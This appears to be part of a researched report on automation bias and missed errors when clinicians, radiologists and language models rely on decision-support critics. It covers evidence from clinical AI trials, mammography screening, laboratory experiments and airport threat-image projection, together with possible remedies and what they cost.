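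Clinicians had good reason to avoid red signals, because Penda tracked how many of each clinician's visits ended with one and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. Before this campaign, clinicians with the tool left almost as many red signals unresolved as those who couldn't see them. By the end, they ended about 20 percent of visits with a red signal, compared with 40 percent in the other group. The campaign probably explains much of the tool's benefit. Rewarding clinicians for clearing warnings may also teach them to treat a green signal as the goal.

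### How a real benefit can hide new misses

Total errors can fall while the errors that the critic misses rise. The table below starts from the estimated rate of diagnostic errors without the tool, but the split between flagged and unflagged errors is invented.

| Diagnostic errors left per 100 visits | Without the tool | With the tool, checking unchanged | With the tool, less checking after green |
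|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the tool flags | 24.5 | 19 | 16 |
| Errors the tool passes as green | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| All errors | 34.5 | 29 | 29 |

In both columns on the right, errors fall by 16 percent, as they did in the study. In the last column, clinicians also overlook 30 percent more of the errors that the tool doesn't flag. The lower total is a good reason for a clinic to use the tool in either case, unless the extra 3 errors per 100 visits in the last column are more dangerous than the ones the tool prevents.

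The safety reports could also miss harm from the tool's silence. In three of the seven reports about patients whose clinicians had AI Consult, the tool had failed to suggest anything safer. One patient received a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy, one child was wrongly diagnosed with peptic ulcer, and in the third case the clinician missed a positive test for *H. pylori*, a stomach infection. Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool did not actively cause harm in any case, which is true in the sense that it recommended nothing dangerous. But if a clinician would have looked up the pregnancy warning without the tool and didn't because no warning appeared, the tool contributed to the error, and the review would have classed the case as a failure to prevent harm.

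Nobody can tell whether that happened. The group without the tool also had three reports in which a hidden red signal might have prevented harm if it had been shown. One of them was about a young adult with chest pain who died. There were only 12 reports in all, too few for a comparison of the groups to mean much.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of the same tool that followed almost immediately and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the result was also consistent with no effect. Experts again rated diagnoses and treatment plans as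 more appropriate when clinicians had the tool.

To assess safety, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that had come with red alerts and judged 92 percent of them safe and appropriate, which shows that clinicians could mostly trust the warnings. The same review of 1,000 green signals, with a matching set from shadow mode, would have shown how far clinicians could trust the absence of a warning.

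The trial also began only four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in its control group may have spent the previous weeks working with AI Consult. If so, they were not a clean unaided baseline, because they may have kept good habits they learned from it or lost some of their own.

Successes are much easier to see than omissions, because a clinician who misses a sign that the tool also misses sends the patient home without knowing there is anything to report. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound, a sign of a possible defect from birth. She credited AI Consult with helping her catch it and said she would have missed it "on any other day". A specialist confirmed the defect.

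### A safety net and a "normal" label

In German breast screening, one AI system both labeled scans in advance and criticized radiologists' decisions afterwards. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues followed 461,818 women at 12 sites in the PRAIM study (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025). Two radiologists read each woman's scans independently. If either found something suspicious, a conference decided whether to recall her for more tests.

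The system showed its assessment only when its confidence was high. It labeled somewhat more than half of the scans "normal", and the radiologist could see this label before reading them, which makes the label a machine-first aid. The other feature, called the safety net, was human-first. The radiologist read the scan without any marks from the AI, and if she judged it clear but the system rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed her where to look again. For the remaining scans, about four in ten, the system showed neither a label nor an alert.

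Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the safety net alerted radiologists to 2,233 scans that they had judged clear. They accepted 1,077 of these alerts, and 204 of the women turned out to have cancer, which is 12 percent of all the cancers found in the group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. This may be slightly too strong, since the second radiologist might have caught some of them, but the number fits the overall result. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, or about 260 more cancers detected in a group of this size.

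Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Some of those women may have had cancer, and only later follow-up can show how many.

The control group provides something close to an unaided baseline for the "normal" label, because the system also assessed those scans but didn't show its results to the radiologists reading them.

| Scans the AI considered normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
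| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled for more tests | 1.23% | 1.08% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 scans | 12.9 | 23.3 |

If radiologists in the AI group had found cancers at the control group's rate, they would have found 36 among these scans instead of 20. The label may have led them to overlook 16 cancers. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6 percent of the time.

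The raw recall figures don't fit that explanation well, because women with a "normal" label were slightly more likely to be recalled in the AI group. If the label had reassured radiologists, they should have sent fewer of these women to a conference and recalled fewer of them. Eisemann and colleagues also suggest that confident "normal" labels may exploit automation bias and so reduce needless recalls.

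A likelier explanation for at least part of the gap is that the radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI viewer. Some preferred it for scans tagged normal and used their usual software for the rest. These radiologists had already seen the AI's tag, so the control group was not entirely unaided. If a scan tagged normal looked odd to a radiologist and she opened it in her usual software, a cancer in that scan could count toward the control group. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted their main results for these choices, but the counts in the table are unadjusted.

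Having a second radiologist also makes any effect of the label harder to detect. For 59 percent of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer. If the label led that radiologist to read less carefully, the other could still find the cancer.

Even if the label did account for all 16 missing cancers, they are few compared with the 204 found after an alert, so the loss would not be visible in the total gain. But a screening program could keep the safety net and drop the label. To decide whether to do so, it would need to know the effect of each feature separately.

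Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the scans tagged normal. The radiologists' work would have fallen by more than half, and they would still have found 16.7 percent more cancers than the control group, compared with 17.6 percent when they read everything. This calculation may understate the value of reading those scans, because it counts only the cancers that radiologists found with the label in use, and the label may have made them less careful. If they had found cancers in these scans at the control group's rate, skipping the scans would have meant missing 36 cancers instead of 20, which is still only about 2 percent of the total.

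Reading times raise the same problem. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a scan labelled normal and 30 seconds on an unlabelled one. They may have relaxed when they saw the label, or the labelled scans may have been easier to read. The study could not measure reading times in the control group.

### The safety net's own silence

Eisemann and colleagues say the safety net limits automation bias because radiologists see its marks only after judging the scan clear. This prevents them from copying the marks, but a radiologist who clears a scan and sees no alert may take the silence as agreement. The system is also silent about many scans that it doesn't confidently classify as normal. Its designers set the threshold so that only about 1.5 percent of scans would score as suspicious enough for an alert.

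The study can't measure how many cancers radiologists cleared without triggering an alert, because it counts only the cancers that screening found. A cancer that the AI and both radiologists missed looks the same in the data as a healthy breast. It shows up only if the woman develops symptoms before her next screening (an "interval cancer") or if that screening finds it.

A Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women has since counted interval cancers. The AI's assessment helped decide whether one or two radiologists would read each scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) reports 12 percent fewer interval cancers with AI than without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. A count of interval cancers is better evidence than a count of detected cancers because it includes cancers that screening missed.

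The interval cancer figure still combines the scans the AI flagged with those it rated as low-risk. The AI could have prevented many interval cancers among the flagged scans while radiologists overlooked a few more among the low-risk ones. To check, the researchers could run the software on the control group's stored scans and compare interval cancers between the two groups among women it rated as low-risk.

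## What reduces omission errors?

Most tests of remedies come from laboratories, because a clinic can't tell whether a remedy has reduced its omission errors unless it can count them. Some sensible-sounding remedies change only how people treat the machine's messages.

### Partners, prompts and instructions

Skitka tested four remedies at once in her follow-up experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The monitor again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student steered and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the gauges and the map while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a copilot's other duties.

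The experimenters told a third of these crews that they could check the monitor's instructions against the gauges and the map, and told another third that they must do so. The remaining third also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of all crews saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

None of this made a significant difference to omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Only the training about errors reduced commission errors, to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 for crews told they could check. Crews told they must check made 3.31 commission errors. The published account by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reports that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

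The "Verify" prompt could not prevent omission errors because it appeared only with the monitor's instructions, and the monitor gave none for the six unannounced events. The order to verify had the same limitation because it applied to those instructions. Similarly, if a prescription critic added "please check the record" to each alert, a doctor would not see the reminder when the critic missed an interaction. The reminder would have to appear at a fixed step, such as signing, whether or not the critic had found anything.

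A partner could have helped with the unannounced events, so the lack of improvement on those is more informative. If each student had missed 31 percent of them independently, pairs would have missed only about 10 percent, or 0.6 of the six events. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference that large. The partners evidently didn't check independently, perhaps because one of them was busy with arithmetic.

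The evidence against training is weaker. If training had cut omission errors by a third, as it did commission errors, crews would have missed about 0.6 fewer events. With 32 crews in each training group, the experiment had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting that. It therefore doesn't rule out a useful reduction, even if training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, as *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes.

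### Accountability for the right thing

Mosier and colleagues found that pilots made no fewer errors when the experimenters held them accountable. But *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students showed less automation bias, and made fewer errors, when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

Both of those standards give people a reason to look for events that the monitor doesn't announce, because missing one counts against them. Many workplace measures don't. Penda Health, for example, ranked its clinicians by how many visits ended with an unresolved red signal. This gave them a reason to deal with warnings but not to look again after a green checkmark.

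*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested accountability with 52 students, who had to tell friends from enemies in a simulated combat task using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable. This is encouraging, but the aid gave advice, so the result probably has more to do with rejecting wrong advice than with noticing what a machine left out.

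In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers. A hospital can hold a doctor accountable for the alerts she dismisses because the software logs them, but it has to find the faults that the critic missed before it can hold her accountable for those.

### Meeting a miss in training

Telling people that a machine can miss things seems to reduce omission errors much less than letting them experience a miss. In a 2008 experiment reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students run a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. To check the system themselves, students had to click on a reading, which then stayed visible for ten seconds, so the log recorded how often they looked.

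The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it missed two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter told them about the misses. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid reported nine faults correctly before missing one. It later missed three more and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

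| | Only warned about failures | Also met misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The difference at the first miss was large, but the percentages represent only 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11. By the second miss, the difference had almost disappeared. A single miss during the test apparently had the same effect on the warned students as training had on the others.

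In the simulator, an uncorrected fault eventually pushed the cabin readings far out of range, so students could discover that the aid had missed it. Doctors seldom get such feedback at work, which is a good reason for their training to include a case where the aid misses something and to reveal the miss afterwards.

Training on misses made no difference to commission errors. About three-quarters of the students in both groups accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper that found the opposite pattern. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't look at the system more often while the aid was silent. So a hospital that shows new doctors examples of bad alerts shouldn't expect them to become more suspicious when no alert appears.

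Extra looking may not explain the benefit. Students who caught the first fault the machine missed had not opened significantly more readings beforehand than those who overlooked it. Students whose training included such misses had also practiced finding unannounced faults, so they may have become better at it.

The test also followed the training in the same session, so nobody knows whether the effect would last through months of reliable operation. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that failures affected people more strongly than a period of reliable operation did. That gives some hope that the lesson lasts, but a laboratory session is much shorter than a year in which the critic flags nothing.

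### Taking the machine away for a while

Another way to restore checking is to have people occasionally do the machine's job. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people steered and managed fuel in a flight simulation for three half-hour sessions while an automated routine monitored the engines. During the first 40 minutes, everyone was poor at noticing when the routine failed.

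Some people took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session before the routine resumed. Afterward, they detected significantly more of the routine's failures. The method also worked when the experimenters returned the task only to people who had been monitoring badly, so interrupting everyone may not be necessary.

For a prescription critic, the equivalent would be to switch off the alerts for a while and tell the doctors. This has been tested on engine monitoring but not on critics. It would remove the doctors' false sense of security, but also the correct alerts.

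In the earlier example, the critic flags 80 percent of faults, and the doctor catches 60 percent of faults alone but only 20 percent of those the critic misses. Together they miss 16 of every 100 faults. If the hospital switches the critic off for a tenth of her prescriptions, and she immediately checks those as well as she did before she had it, she misses four of the ten faults in that tenth. To keep the total at 16, she can miss only 12 of the other 90. The critic leaves 18 of those 90 unflagged, so she would have to catch a third of the 18 instead of a fifth.

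That may be achievable, but a hospital could avoid most of the risk by having her record her decision before the alerts appear. The correct alerts would still protect her. But the delay would not give her the benefit that people in the simulation got from ten minutes of manual control unless she checked as if no alerts were coming.

### Planted faults

Airports use a method that keeps screeners searching and measures how well they do it. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns and other threats into X-ray images of passengers' bags. The pictures appear at random throughout a screener's shift, and the system records the screener's responses. Officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent.

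There are good reasons to expect planted images of weapons to help screeners miss fewer real ones. Real weapons are so rare that a screener can work for a long time without seeing one, and people who seldom find anything tend to miss more of what is there. Planted images make threats appear more often and give screeners feedback they almost never get from real bags.

Faults are likewise rarer among the cases a critic passes in silence. In the running example, 20 of the 830 prescriptions the critic passes are faulty, or 2.4 percent. Planting another 20 faulty prescriptions would raise the share to 4.7 percent, so a reviewer would find one about twice as often.

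Planted faults would also show how well people check. Ten would be enough for a rough test. A doctor who catches 20 percent of unflagged faults would find at least four of the ten only about one time in eight, while one who catches 60 percent would do so about 19 times in 20.

Planting faults is easier when people review others' work than when they review their own. Screeners examine other people's bags, and a pharmacist reviewing other people's prescriptions could be shown a planted one in the same way. But a doctor reviewing her own order knows what she entered, so the software would have to change it, for example by altering the dose, and restore it before it reached the pharmacy. If the restoration failed, the test could harm a patient. Using fictional patients would be safer, but it would work only if doctors couldn't easily tell them from real ones.

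Airports have a similar problem, because some planted images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger studied this in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* by giving security officers a simulated screening task with images from an international airport. If officers learn to recognize badly inserted images, they can score well without getting better at finding bombs.

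Planted threats are widely used in baggage screening, but that setting does not test whether they help people catch faults that a silent critic has missed. To test this, researchers would have to plant faults in work that a critic had passed and count how many of the *unplanted* faults people caught.

### Making the blank screen mean something

The remedies so far are meant to change the person. Designers could also change the machine, so that it shows different displays for the situations that now all produce the same blank screen.

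Some designs show whether the critic is running. Penda's green checkmark does this, and the NTSB wanted airliners to have a light that comes on when the takeoff warning loses power. But a critic that is running can still lack the relevant rule, and Penda did not introduce the checkmark to study how carefully clinicians check.

A coverage statement would give more information. For the man with angina, it might read: "Checked against the six drugs in this record. Drugs from hospital clinics not included." Such statements are still mainly a proposal. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also makes recommendations about users, technical design and organizations in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. It bases them on case studies, including one on Tesla. Case studies can suggest what went wrong, but they can't show how many errors a remedy would prevent.

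The statement could save the doctor hours in the example where the critic catches every ordinary fault but misses all 20 clashes with specialist drugs. The critic passes 830 prescriptions, of which 92 are for patients who take specialist drugs. Rechecking all 830 for 30 seconds each would take almost seven hours. If the statement led the doctor to recheck only the 92, she would need 46 minutes and find the same faults, because the other 738 contain none.

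This works only if the software can identify which records are likely to be incomplete, perhaps from the patient's appointments at a specialist clinic. A general notice that "some drugs may be missing" would apply to all 830 prescriptions, so she wouldn't know where to look.

A coverage statement could also backfire. The doctor may read "checked against the six drugs in this record" as a promise that the order is safe and overlook the sentence after it. If the first sentence is wrong because a rule has stopped working, she may be worse off than with a blank screen.

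### When language models receive false assurances

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested the effects of false assurances in an October 2026 experiment with language models in place of people. They gave 11 model configurations pieces of C and C++ code, along with notes from a code scanner, and asked whether the code contained a security flaw. Some notes were true, some falsely reported that a safety check was present, and others falsely reported that one was missing. One false assurance cited line 12 as the place where the program tested a number, but that line only ended the function.

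False assurances did more harm than false alarms. The model deepseek-chat found 75 percent of the flawed functions with true notes, but 64 percent with false assurances about the same operations. In a follow-up, four of seven models lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce any model's accuracy, and sometimes improved it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing safety check and found it.

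During the audit, Deepseek-chat disputed 80 percent of the false alarms but only 28 percent of the false assurances, most of which it hadn't checked. When Liu and Gao had it check each claim separately, it refuted 79 percent of the false alarms and 76 percent of the false assurances.

They then tried several ways of making deepseek-chat more skeptical. The table shows the share of flawed functions the model found despite false assurances.

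| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Presenting assurances as claims to verify | 64% to 82% at first, but 38% to 45% on new code |
| Printing the cited line of code beside each note (provenance) | No effect |
| Auditing the code before seeing the notes, then reconsidering | Up 5 percentage points |
| Checking each note separately and listing the ones the code contradicts | 59% to 72% in development, 54% to 66% on new code |

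The rise from 38 to 45 percent could easily be chance, as could the five-point gain from committing first, although committing first did help the model use true notes a little better. Independent verification was the only remedy that still worked on new code, and it did not reduce accuracy when the notes were true. With a second model, qwen-plus, detection rose from 78 to 84 percent under independent verification, but this could also be chance.

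Provenance didn't help even though the printed line contradicted the note. The model didn't use that line, much like the medical students who opened the right reference page but still prescribed the dangerous drug.

When the separate check found that a note was false, Liu and Gao either removed the note or listed it as contradicted by the code. During development, removing false notes raised detection by six points, and listing them raised it by 13. The model apparently benefited more from a statement that something was wrong than from the absence of an assurance.

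None of this shows how doctors would respond to a coverage statement, because language models differ from people and an explicit assurance differs from a blank screen. But it applies directly to critics built from a language model and a scanner. If the scanner wrongly reports that a safety check is present, the model may accept the report and raise no warning. The programmer then sees neither a warning nor the false report that prevented it. Verifying the scanner's reports separately would reduce the critic's misses, which helps even a programmer who never double-checks the code.

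### What the remedies cost

Independent verification doubled the number of calls to the model. When people do the checking, they need more time. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources together with an AI agent, and the half who expected to justify their strategy took longer. A busy clinic may not have that time, and if it demands more checking without allowing extra time, doctors will probably spend less time on something else.

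People who are more suspicious may also find more faults that aren't there. Suppose training raises the share of unflagged faults that a doctor catches from 20 to 60 percent. Among the 830 prescriptions that the critic passes, she catches eight more of the 20 faulty ones. If she also changes 5 percent of the 810 sound ones, she makes about 40 needless changes, or five for every extra fault she catches. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how harmful those changes are. Bahner and colleagues measured how many real faults their students overlooked, but not how often students who had seen the machine miss faults reported faults that weren't there.

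A more sensitive critic raises more false alarms. Slides published by the National Academies describe a "cry wolf" effect, in which people trust an aid less than they should and ignore it or turn it off. A doctor who turns off the critic no longer mistakes its silence for approval, but she also loses its correct warnings.

Doctors could also come to ignore coverage statements, even though they aren't warnings. If a statement takes three seconds to read and appears on all 830 unflagged prescriptions, reading them takes about 40 minutes per 1,000 orders. Doctors who already click alerts away without thinking are unlikely to spend that time on a sentence that hardly ever changes. Showing it only for the 92 patients with specialist drugs would cut the reading time to less than five minutes, but doctors would then also have to interpret its absence from the other 738 screens.
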